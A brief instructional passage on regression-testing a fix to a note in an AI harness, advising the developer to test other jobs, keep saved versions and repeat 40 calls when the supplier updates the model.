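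A fix can cause new errors, so the developer should test it on other jobs as well as the one that failed. For example, the harness might start asking about dates the user has already given. She should keep the saved conversation and both versions of the note, and repeat the 40 calls whenever the supplier updates the model, because the updated model may respond differently to the same note.
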